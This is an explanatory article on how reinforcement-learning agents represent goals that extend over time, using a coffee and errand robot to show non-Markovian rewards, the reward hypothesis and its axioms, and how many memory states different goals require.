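# Goals over long time horizons: how an agent can represent them, and how many states they require

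## What is a goal that extends over time, and what counts as a state?

A temporally extended goal is a goal whose success depends on a sequence of events, so the current situation alone may not show whether an agent has met it. Examples include running every errand on a list and answering a request within an hour. These goals fit awkwardly into reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers usually reward an agent according to its current state, so an agent with a temporally extended goal also needs some record of the past. That record can take anything from a single bit to more memory than any computer has.

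The classic example comes from *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996), which describes a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier, perhaps within the last k steps. If the robot puts down a cup on Monday that somebody ordered, and the same cup in the same office on Tuesday when nobody ordered it, the two situations look identical, but only Monday's delivery earns the reward.

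Whether this is a problem depends on what the state contains. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, specify that the coffee reward depends on history if the state records only current requests and deliveries. If the office had a whiteboard listing every open order, and the robot could always see it, the current state would be enough to determine whether a delivery earns the reward, and the robot would need no memory.

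### The standard model

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent receives the environment state s, a description of its current situation, and chooses an action a. It then receives a reward r and a new state s′. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a delivery robot, the states might be places in a building and the actions might be moves between them.

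A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. "At the lift, go up nine times out of ten" is a fragment of one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the fifth step adds 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, to the return. With γ = 0, the return is just the next reward.

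The history is everything up to now, hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ). For the delivery robot it is a log of every place visited and every move made. A state has the Markov property if the rest of this log adds nothing to a prediction made from the current state and action:

Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The arrangement of pieces on a chessboard is not quite a state in this sense. A player may castle only if the king and the rook have never moved, and the board does not show whether they have. Chess programs therefore store castling rights alongside the board.

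That small fix follows a general rule that the state must include anything in the past that affects what happens next. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, call this rule, the Markov property, "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", and they explicitly allow part of the state to be memory. What the state must include depends on the task, so *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, a cognitive science paper, treats a state representation as a compact description of the environment for a particular task. The robot may need different states for different goals, even in the same building.

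*DeepDFA* (2026), a paper on combining temporal logic with neural networks, notes that the Markov property can fail because the reward depends on history, because the transitions do, or both. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the most general case, in which the next observation and the reward can each depend on all earlier observations and actions. The coffee robot is a narrower case, because its next position depends only on its current position and the direction it moves. Only its reward depends on history, which researchers call a non-Markovian reward.

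### Why the usual algorithms need the Markov property

Dynamic programming, the classical way to solve an MDP, works out how good each action is from how good the next state is. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The values attached to s′ have to serve for every history that ends there. That is a great saving when the Markov property holds. When it fails, two histories can end in s′ with different prospects, and no single set of values is right for both.

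Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the same quantities without knowing the transition probabilities. After each step the agent adjusts one entry in a table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the gap between what the agent just experienced and the table's prediction, and the step size α sets how much of that gap to correct. According to *Q-learning*, a later section of Sutton and Barto's textbook, the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the environment is an MDP, the agent keeps updating every state-action pair, and the step sizes shrink suitably.

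Cone and Clopath (2024), in *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration*, consider an agent that walks across a grid of nine numbered cells to a reward port in cell 9. The reward is +1 if the agent has passed through a cue in cell 5, and −1 if it has not. The last move, from cell 8 to cell 9, is worth either +1 or −1, but a table indexed by location has only one entry for it. If the agent passes the cue on 60% of its runs, that entry hovers around 0.2, which matches neither reward. The route through the cue and the route around it both lead to cell 8, so the table also gives the agent no reason to prefer the cue.

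A smooth learning curve is no evidence that the state contains enough of the past, because an algorithm can converge even when the state is not Markov. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the process's long-run behaviour, Q-learning with a simple table-like representation still converges in this case, but to the solution of a different MDP that matches the average long-run behaviour of the original process. With more general linear approximations, it may not converge.

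### A robot with five errands

A slightly larger grid can illustrate several kinds of goal. Suppose a robot can move north, south, east or west on a 5 by 5 grid, like the one in Sutton and Barto's chapter. A move that would take it off the grid leaves it where it is. Each of five cells has an errand, which the robot does just by entering the cell: collect the post, deliver coffee, water a plant, empty a bin or drop off a parcel. Three other cells are the desk, where the robot picks up a request for coffee; the door panel, where it knocks; and the meeting room. The robot's sensors detect only which cell it is in, so there are 25 environment states.

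Here are five goals for this robot:

- **Fixed order.** Do the five errands in the order just given.
- **Any order.** Do all five errands, in whatever order is convenient.
- **Repetition.** Water the plant ten times.
- **Deadline.** Deliver coffee within k steps of a request.
- **Precondition.** Never enter the meeting room before knocking.

The robot's current cell isn't enough to settle any of them. A robot at the plant may be there for the first time or the tenth, and one in the meeting room may or may not have knocked.

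Ordinary wording also leaves choices open, and each choice changes what the robot must remember. If the errands have a fixed order, a detour to the bin between post and coffee may or may not spoil the attempt. Bacchus and colleagues distinguish a strict version, in which each step must immediately follow the last, from a looser one that allows other steps in between. They also distinguish rewarding every delivery after a request from rewarding only the first. A deadline can be graded too. In their example, the reward is r₁ + r₂ + r₃ for a response in one step, r₂ + r₃ for two steps and r₃ for three. The knocking goal closely resembles an example in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018), whose formula requires a robot to get fresh permission each time it enters a restricted area. Someone who says "knock first" may mean that, or may think one knock is enough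 for the day.

In the rest of this discussion the robot may make detours, only the first delivery after a request counts, and one knock is enough.

### Adding a memory state

The remedy is to give the robot a memory state that records only the part of the past that matters to its goal. If we ignore the deadline, one bit is enough for coffee on request. This bit, m, is 1 when coffee has been requested but has not yet arrived. It starts at 0, becomes 1 when the robot enters the desk cell, returns to 0 when the robot delivers coffee, and otherwise stays the same.

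Pair the bit with the robot's cell and the result is a combined state (s, m). There are 25 × 2 = 50 of these. The reward now has a simple rule: pay 1 when the robot enters the coffee cell with m = 1, and 0 otherwise. Nothing earlier in the log matters. The transitions are Markov as well, because the new bit depends only on the old bit and the new cell:

P(s′, m′ | s, m, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(m′ | m, s′)

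The second factor is always 0 or 1, since the bit follows a fixed rule. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses this factorisation for any finite record of this type. Ordinary Q-learning now works, with a table of 200 entries instead of 100. In Cone and Clopath's grid, adding the bit splits cell 8 into two copies, and the final step is worth +1 from one copy and −1 from the other.

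Changing the goal may require changing only the update rule. If every delivery after the first request earns a reward, the robot uses the same bit but never resets it.

Bacchus and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the enlarged process is also optimal for the original problem, provided that the two processes have the same transitions between cells and, when the record starts out empty, pay the same reward along every possible history. The robot can follow this policy while seeing only cells, because it can update the record from each new cell it sees. Bacchus and colleagues also gave an algorithm that builds the enlarged process from a logical description of the goal, so the designer doesn't have to invent the bits by hand.

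Keeping the whole log restores the Markov property for any goal, but the number of possible logs grows quickly. With four moves available at each step, the robot has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of moves after ten steps, and the number quadruples with every further step. Bacchus and colleagues observe that even the goal "reach G at some point", which needs one bit, could require an unlimited amount of history under this approach. Brafman and colleagues note that the number of states strongly affects the running time of most algorithms for MDPs, so the main question is how little one can add to the state and still make the reward Markov.

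Choosing the right bit, however, requires knowing the goal. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* uses the task of touching a red tile and then a blue one, for which a designer would normally add a bit recording whether the red tile has been touched. When a program has to infer the goal by watching someone perform the task, nobody knows in advance which tile needs a bit.

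### Expression, size and difficulty

Three questions about a goal that extends over time are easy to confuse: whether a reward can express it, how many states it needs, and how hard it is to learn. The answer to one does not always determine the answers to the others.

A designer can't write down a reward for each history, because there are infinitely many, and so needs a compact notation for the goal, such as a logical formula or a small machine. A given notation may be unable to express some goals. Even when a short formula can express a goal, the number of states required can be exponential in the formula's length.

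The number of states also doesn't determine how hard a goal is to learn. Suppose some goal for the grid robot needs 20 memory states, which makes 25 × 20 = 500 combined states. R-Max, an algorithm that samples each state-action pair until it has a reliable estimate, would treat these as 2,000 unrelated pairs and, at ten samples each, need 20,000 samples. Yet the effect of moving north from a given cell is the same whatever the robot remembers. Trapasso and colleagues' QR-Max algorithm therefore learns the effect of each of the 100 pairs of cell and move only once, which takes 1,000 samples. Because the memory follows a fixed rule, QR-Max then needs to see each of the 500 pairings of memory state and new cell only once, for a total of 1,500 samples. In their experiments, on five maps with seven tasks each, QR-Max needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much experience as standard R-Max and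 several other methods. QR-Max assumes that the agent can observe its memory state at every step.

Learning can be slow even when the state count is small. If the robot is rewarded only after completing the fifth errand, it gets no guidance until it has completed all five by chance, however well it keeps track of its progress. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict on the goal with a graded measure of how well the agent is doing, which provides rewards along the way. In some of the environments tested, agents trained on the graded measure did better than those trained on the verdict alone.

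## Can a reward based on the current state express the goals people have?

Nobody knows what share of everyday human goals depends on a course of events, but one experiment shows what goals people invent for themselves. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked each participant to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. The games took place in a simulated 3D room that resembles a child's bedroom, full of balls, blocks and other objects. Participants described their games in plain English and could play and revise them. The researchers dropped duplicates, unclear entries, games that broke the rules and two that were too complex to model, which left 98 games.

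They then translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Every program has a description of play and a scoring rule, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. The word "then" introduces a series of conditions that the player must satisfy one after another, with no gaps. Within the series, "once" marks a condition that must be true in a single state, and "hold" marks one that must stay true in every state until the next condition takes over. Throwing a ball into a bin comes out roughly like this:

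- once: the player is holding the ball
- hold: the ball is moving and the player is not holding it
- once: the ball is in the bin and has stopped moving

A ball in a bin looks the same whether the player threw it or walked over and dropped it in. So even the simple game of throwing a ball into a bin is a temporally extended goal, although it needs only a few memory states: not started, ball in hand, and ball in flight. The language also has an "at-end" condition for goals that depend only on how the room looks when play stops.

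Because each goal is a program, a computer can score a recording of someone playing. Davidson and colleagues wrote an interpreter that turns a program into a reward machine, which has a finite number of states, tracks the player's progress and awards points. They also counted 126 distinct combinations of a time word and a condition across the 98 games. The most common combination, the middle line of the throwing example, occurred 62 times, and half of the combinations occurred only once.

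We can't infer from these counts how many human goals need memory, because the participants were inventing games in a room full of balls. Games probably involve more sequences than a wish for a warm house does. Davidson and colleagues also see no obvious way to write some goals, such as "I want to do well in school", as programs.

To find out whether the language captured something about how people make up goals, the researchers built a system that writes new games. It scores each candidate on 89 features, using weights it learned by distinguishing the 98 real games from 100,352 corrupted versions. An evolutionary search then looks for varied games with high scores. A second group of 100 people rated real and generated games without knowing which were which. Some generated games had the same general makeup as a human game, such as the same number of throwing and stacking elements. Their ratings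 did not differ statistically significantly from those of the human games on any of seven questions, including how fun and how human-like the games were. They were also not near-copies of the human games, since more than half of the relevant recorded play counted towards both games in only 7 of 30 pairs. Generated games of a kind that no participant had invented received lower ratings for fun, clarity and human-likeness.

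The raters agreed with one another only weakly, so the study could have missed a small difference. The ratings also measure only how plausible the generated games are, so they are not evidence that people's minds store goals as programs.

Artificial agents that set their own goals have pursued a narrower range of goals. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) surveyed methods for building these agents and reported that all the approaches they reviewed used goals that an agent can check from any single state, such as "put the block here" but not "jump twice". They attributed this to the Markov property. To get around it, they suggested adding hand-made features to the state, such as the difference between the current state and the first one, or giving the reward function its own memory, which few researchers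 had tried.

This no longer describes reinforcement learning in general, and it never quite did. Bacchus and colleagues already handled rewards for sequences in 1996, and the recent QR-Max and DeepDFA methods are for goals of this type. Colas and colleagues themselves mention an exception, in which agents learned rewards from verbal descriptions of behaviour over time. Agents that invent their own goals seem to have changed less. Davidson and colleagues still described these agents' goals as impoverished, and wrote that they often came from object positions, short descriptions or limited mechanisms for handling time.

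### The reward hypothesis

The narrow range of goals in that survey could reflect either habit or a limit on what rewards can express. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, thinks there is no such limit. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

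The strongest case for it comes from decision theory, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set it out in detail. Imagine an office manager who ranks possible days for the delivery robot, where each day is a complete history, and who also ranks gambles between such days. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for rankings like hers:

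- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

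Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over histories such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. From there it is a short step to a reward. Pay the robot, for each new step t after a history h, the amount by which that step changes the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The intermediate terms cancel, so these rewards sum to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. For the coffee goal, u is 0 until the robot delivers a coffee that somebody requested and 1 from then on, so the reward is 1 at the delivery and 0 at every other step. Any preferences that satisfy the axioms therefore have a matching reward, however much the goal depends on the past.

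A critic of the hypothesis can still reject an axiom. Some philosophers deny completeness because they think values such as justice and mercy are not always comparable. Others cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who documented many ways human choices depart from the theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a rational goal and pursue it irrationally. That explains mistakes people make in pursuing what they want, but it is less convincing when their goals are themselves inconsistent.

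Goals with a hard limit cause a different problem, because they can violate independence. Suppose the manager wants as many deliveries as possible, but an average of no more than 0.1 spills a day. Plan A averages one delivery a day and no spills. Plan B averages three deliveries and 0.15 spills, which is over the limit, so she prefers A. Now suppose she tosses a coin each morning and leaves the robot parked on heads. Plan A then averages half a delivery a day, while plan B averages one and a half deliveries and 0.075 spills. Plan B is now within the limit, so she prefers it. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure. No utility function over histories can match preferences like these, so a longer memory won't help.

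The argument from the four axioms also does not show that the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The usual algorithms need a Markov reward, but the reward in the formula above may depend on the whole of h.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, investigated how much that restriction rules out. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. One way to define the task is to list the policies Alice would accept. The paper considers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A reward expresses Alice's task if all the policies on her list have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.

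Their main counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Suppose either action takes Bob to the other state, so he goes back and forth forever. There are four policies, written 11, 12, 21 and 22, with the action for the left state first. Alice will accept 12 or 21, because she wants Bob to use a different action in each state and doesn't care which action he uses in which state.

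Let the rewards for the two actions be x₁ and x₂ in the left state and y₁ and y₂ in the right. Starting on the left, policy ij collects xᵢ, then yⱼ, then xᵢ again, and so on. Its return is

V(ij) = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

Whatever four rewards Alice chooses, V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21), because each side includes each reward once. If 12 and 21 both return 10, then 11 and 22 return 20 in total, so they can't both return less than 10.

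The policy improvement theorem, a basic result about MDPs, gives a more general reason. It implies that an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, improving the policy with each change. Suppose some reward made 12 and 21 better than the other two policies. Then one of them, say 12, would be optimal. If 21 were not optimal, changing its action in one of the states would improve it. But either change leads to 11 or 22, which Alice needs to be worse. If 21 were also optimal, both actions would be optimal in both states, so all four policies would tie.

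The same reasoning rules out other lists of acceptable policies where changing one policy into another, one change at a time, means passing through policies that are not on the list. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The four acceptable policies differ from one another in every cell, and almost all the policies in between, which mix directions, are unacceptable.

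To see how often this happens, they generated random lists of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the lists but not all. The proportion they could express fell as the policies on a list became more different from one another. Because the lists were random and not a sample of what people want, these proportions are weak evidence of how often Markov rewards can express human goals.

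Abel and colleagues' algorithm may be more useful to a designer. It either finds a Markov reward for a given list or reports that none exists. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the list, but the list can be enormous. Our robot with 25 cells and four moves has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵. They also proved that, for some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments but no single reward works in all of them. So Alice may need to know which building Bob will work in before she can write his reward.

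A reward based on the current state fails to express the coffee goal for a simpler reason. A single move needs two different rewards, so we can see the problem without comparing policies. In the two-state example, by contrast, Bob can carry out either acceptable policy without memory, and the difficulty is making the reward favour exactly those two.

Alice might even get her coffee with a Markov reward. She could reward the robot for every move around a fixed loop that passes through the desk and the coffee cell, and it would pick up a request and deliver a coffee on each lap. But she would be rewarding the route rather than the delivery, and she would have to write a new reward if someone put a filing cabinet on the route.

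Memory solves both problems. In the two-state example, one bit that records Bob's last action is enough, because Alice can then give him a reward of 1 whenever he switches actions. Policies 12 and 21 earn this reward on every step after the first, and policies 11 and 22 never earn it.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. Unlike Abel and colleagues, they start from preferences over histories, without referring to a particular environment. They add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to the four above.

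Take a single step t, which consists of one observation and one action, and two possible continuations, A and B. Write t·A for the history in which t comes first and A follows. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. In other words, putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the gap between them, but it can't widen or reverse the gap, and the amount of shrinkage can't depend on what the futures contain.

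Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two gambles so that it applies directly to preferences, without presupposing any numbers. For instance, when γ(t) = 1, a coin toss between t·A and B must be as good as a coin toss between t·B and A. The manager has the same probability of going through step t in either gamble, and she must not mind whether that step delays A or B.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward represents them, together with a discount that may vary from step to step. Half of the proof fits in a few lines. Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and call the utility of the single step t its reward, r(t). The equation above then becomes

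u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the ordinary return from reinforcement learning, the reward for the first step plus the discounted value of everything after it. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The coffee goal violates the fifth axiom. Let t be the step in which the robot picks up a request, A a move into the coffee cell, and B a move into an empty cell. Without a request, both moves are worth 0, so u(A) − u(B) = 0. After a request, A is worth 1 more than B. The axiom requires this difference to equal γ(t) times 0, but that product is 0 for every value of γ(t).

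Alice's two-state task breaks the axiom in another way. She prefers action 2 on the right if Bob has just used action 1 on the left, and action 1 if he has just used action 2. Bob's earlier action reverses her preference, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't reverse a preference.

The bit for open requests removes the coffee violation, because it makes a requested delivery and an unrequested one different steps. The theorem also allows someone other than the agent to keep track of requests. Bowling and colleagues consider a designer who observes more than the agent does and sends it the rewards. A manager who remembers the request can therefore give the correct reward to a robot that remembers nothing. But the reward for entering the coffee cell would then vary for reasons the robot couldn't observe, and its table would settle on an average, as in Cone and Clopath's grid.

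### When combining goals creates a need for memory

Two goals with different discount rates can each have a Markov reward while their combination has none. Suppose coffee is worth 2 but loses half its value with each step of delay, while post is worth 1 and loses only a tenth. The manager adds the two discounted values, and the robot has time for only one errand.

| Steps before the robot can choose | Value of coffee | Value of post |
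|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

Judged from the start of the day, the robot should choose coffee if the choice comes after zero steps or one, and post if it comes after two. Repeating the same idle step therefore reverses the preference, which the fifth axiom forbids. By the theorem, then, no Markov reward over cells produces the manager's ranking, even if the discount varies from step to step. A robot that reapplied the formula at every step would always choose coffee, so after two steps it would abandon the plan that looked best at the start.

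The robot must track how much time has passed or, equivalently, how much weight each goal has left. For this choice, a counter that stops at 2 is enough. With other pairs of rewards, the better choice changes at other times, so a longer list of errands may need a longer count. Bowling and colleagues cite a related 2022 proof by Silviu Pitis and two co-authors that some problems with several objectives do not reduce to a single scalar objective.

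A risk-averse agent may also need memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a payment of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the two chance payments are equally likely, an agent that always chooses 1 receives an average total of 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. An agent that chooses the opposite of its first payment always receives a total of 1. Someone who deducts more than two points from the average total per unit of variance will prefer the second plan, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first payment. Bowling and colleagues note that a larger state solves this problem too.

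### From what a reward can express to what it costs

All of these fixes add information to the state, and a state that included the whole history would make any history-based reward Markov. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore reply that the counterexamples only work because they leave necessary information out of the state.

Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that they take the environment and its states as given. They also doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. The two positions are compatible. If the states are fixed, as they are for a robot that senses only its cell and keeps no record, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. If the designer may enlarge the state, every goal that has a utility function over histories also has a Markov reward. Goals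 like the limit on spills have no such utility function and need other methods, such as optimising under an explicit constraint.

The remaining disagreement is about how much experience and memory a history-based reward requires. An agent that treats its full history as its state almost never returns to a state it has seen before, so Q-learning has hardly any repeated experience to average. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

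A goal can also be awkward to write as a reward even when a suitable reward exists. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) criticise the habit of turning every goal directly into a reward function, which they consider inadequate both for people who specify goals for machines and for agents that set their own goals.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) applies the linguistic distinction between form and meaning to goals. A reward function is a form, and its meaning is the ranking of policies that it produces. If Alice doubles every reward, she changes the form but keeps the meaning, just as two sentences can describe the same event in different words.

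The choice of form matters when someone wants to combine goals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best route to the same big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. A notation that makes goals easy to combine is therefore useful even if it can't express any new goals.

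Abel and Ho compare goal languages by what each makes easy and what each can express. The table below gives part of their comparison.

| Goal language | Supports dynamic programming? | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Yes | The baseline |
| First-order logic (statements about objects in a state) | Yes | Same as Markov reward |
| Average reward per step | Yes | Greater |
| Reward with constraints | Yes | Greater |
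| Strict order of priorities | No | Greater |
| "Good enough" targets | Unknown | Greater |
| Temporal logic (statements with "eventually", "until" and so on) | Yes | Greater, including time and regular expressions |
| Reward-producing programs | Varies | Greater, including time and composition |

Temporal logic can express goals about time, which Markov rewards cannot, and it still supports dynamic programming, but only after someone has converted the formula into memory states and added them to the MDP. The table doesn't show how many states this takes, so a formula that needs one extra bit has the same entry as one that needs a million memory states. Abel and Ho observe that work on this subject has so far paid little attention to computational complexity and description length.

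## How many states does a goal over time require?

After 20 steps, the grid robot could have made any of 4²⁰ sequences of moves, or about 1.1 trillion, but most of the differences between them are irrelevant to a given goal. A robot that has collected the post and now has to deliver coffee doesn't need to remember how it got to the post. The number of memory states required varies a great deal between goals. Two states, or one bit, are enough for "knock before you go in", but a goal that sounds just as simple can need over a thousand.

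### Counting for each kind of goal

When the five errands have a fixed order, the robot only needs to track how many it has completed, from 0 to 5. That takes 6 memory states, or k + 1 for k errands.

When the errands can be done in any order, the robot must keep track of which ones it has completed. Each of the five is either done or not done, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, or 2ᵏ for k errands. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the same count for reward machines, with one state for each subset of completed subtasks. It adds that an agent may have to explore up to k! orders (120 for five errands) to find the best one.

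The robot doesn't have to remember which of those orders it followed. It has the same three errands left whether it did the post and then the bin or the reverse. But suppose that once the robot has finished, the manager pays it at every visit to the desk, and the amount depends on the order in which it first did the errands. Now it must remember the order. There is 1 possible record with no errands, 5 with one, 20 with two, 60 with three, 120 with four and 120 with five, which makes 326.

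To water the plant ten times, the robot must count from 0 to 10, which takes 11 memory states. In general, counting to n takes n + 1 states. If the count has no upper limit, no finite number of states is enough, and *Reward Machines* (2020) gives this kind of counting as an example of what a reward machine cannot express. If the robot must visit each of k places c times, it needs a separate count for each place, which takes (c + 1)ᵏ memory states. Visiting each of the five errand cells twice takes 3⁵ = 243 states, and visiting each ten times takes 11⁵ = 161,051.

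If the goal is to deliver coffee within ten steps of a request, the robot needs to remember how many steps have passed since the latest open request. It can forget earlier requests, because the latest one always leaves the most time. This count runs from 0 to 9, since after ten steps the next move would be too late. One more memory state covers the case where no request is open or the time has run out, for a total of 11 memory states.

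Under a similarly worded goal, the robot earns a point whenever it was at the plant exactly ten steps ago. Each visit earns its own point at its own time, so a new visit doesn't replace an old one. The robot needs one bit for each of the last ten steps, and at every step it drops the oldest bit and adds a new one. Ten bits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values. Bacchus and colleagues use the general form, "P held n steps ago", to show that some short and natural goals need 2ⁿ distinctions.

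The number of memory states the knocking goal requires depends on when the manager checks. If she fines the robot as soon as it enters without knocking, the robot needs only two states, to record whether it has knocked. If she judges the whole day at the end, it needs a third state to record that it has already broken the rule.

The table multiplies each count by the 25 cells of the grid.

| Goal | Memory states, in general | For the grid robot | Combined states |
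|---|---|---|---|
| Knock first, with a fine for breaches | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Knock first, judged at the end of the day | 3 | 3 | 75 |
| Five errands in a fixed order | k + 1 | 6 | 150 |
| Water the plant ten times | n + 1 | 11 | 275 |
| Coffee within ten steps of a request | k + 1 | 11 | 275 |
| Five errands in any order | 2ᵏ | 32 | 800 |
| Two visits to each of five places | (c + 1)ᵏ | 243 | 6,075 |
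| Five errands in any order, when the order matters later | sum of k!/(k − i)! for i from 0 to k | 326 | 8,150 |
| At the plant exactly ten steps ago | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 25,600 |

### When two histories can share a memory state

So far, the counts only show that these memories are large enough. To show that no smaller memory would work, we can use an idea that John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed in the 1950s to study formal languages. Two histories can share a memory state exactly when every possible future would lead to the same result for the goal after either history.

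If the robot has just two errands, post and coffee, and can do them in any order, there are four kinds of history. We can test each one against three possible futures. The entries show whether the robot has completed both errands by the end.

| Errands done so far | Does nothing more | Then collects post | Then delivers coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No |
| Post only | No | No | Yes |
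| Coffee only | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a robot used the same memory state for "post only" and "coffee only", and then delivered coffee. Its memory changes by a fixed rule, so it would end up in the same memory state in both cases, even though it would have finished in one and still have to collect the post in the other. The two cases therefore need different memory states. Every pair of rows in the table differs in at least one column, so the same argument applies to every pair, and the robot needs at least four memory states. Four are also enough, because the set of completed errands determines the outcome of any future.

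If the post has to come before the coffee, the "coffee only" row changes. Collecting the post next no longer finishes the job, so the row's entries become no, no and no, the same as for "neither". Longer futures don't distinguish the two histories either, because in both cases the robot still has to collect the post and then deliver coffee. The two histories can therefore share a memory state, which leaves three states, or k + 1.

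Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if every possible future brings the same rewards after h as after h′. This equivalence sorts all histories into groups, and the smallest possible number of memory states is the number of groups.

The memory needs at least one state per group. For any two histories from different groups, some future brings different rewards after each. If the two histories shared a memory state, the memory would go through the same states during that future, so it couldn't account for the difference. One state per group is also enough, because the robot can always work out its next group from its current group and the next event e. Suppose instead that h and h′ were equivalent but "h, then e" and "h′, then e" were not. Some future f would then separate the longer histories, so "e, then f" would separate h from h′, which contradicts their equivalence.

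The same test proves the other counts:

- **Any order.** Suppose one history includes the bin and another doesn't. Let the robot now do exactly the errands that are missing from the first history. It finishes in the first case, but in the second it still has to empty the bin.
- **Order matters later.** If two histories contain the same errands in different orders, let the robot do the rest and go to the desk. It receives different amounts.
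- **Exactly ten steps ago.** If two ten-bit records differ in some position, let the robot wait until that bit is the oldest. The next step earns a point in one case and not in the other.

*How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* (Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equivalence for goals of eventually completing some pattern of events. A finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states by fixed rules as it reads events, can recognise success exactly when the equivalence produces finitely many groups.

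A designer doesn't have to find the groups by hand. Bacchus and colleagues point out that a variant of the standard method for minimising automata can merge equivalent states in time polynomial in the size of the original process. The designer can therefore start with a record that stores more than necessary, as long as a computer can hold the resulting process before its states are merged.

### Several goals at once

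If the manager sets two unrelated goals, the robot must track its progress on both, so the numbers of memory states they require multiply. Watering the plant ten times while following the knocking rule takes 11 × 2 = 22 states. Ten unrelated rules that need one bit each take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The formula (c + 1)ᵏ also comes from this multiplication, since visiting each of k places c times combines k counting goals that need c + 1 states each.

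The product is only an upper limit, because goals can share events. Suppose the manager pays one bonus for completing all five errands in any order and a different bonus for completing them in the listed order. The product is 32 × 6 = 192, but only 47 of these pairs of states can occur. Once the robot has completed the first three errands in order, post, coffee and plant must all be done, which leaves 4 of the 32 subsets of completed errands.

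The layout of the building can also rule out memory states. The count of 32 assumes the robot can reach any errand without passing through the others. If all five errands lie along a corridor and the robot starts at one end, it can only do them in the order it meets them, so only 6 of the 32 subsets occur. If it starts with two errands on its left and three on its right, 12 occur.

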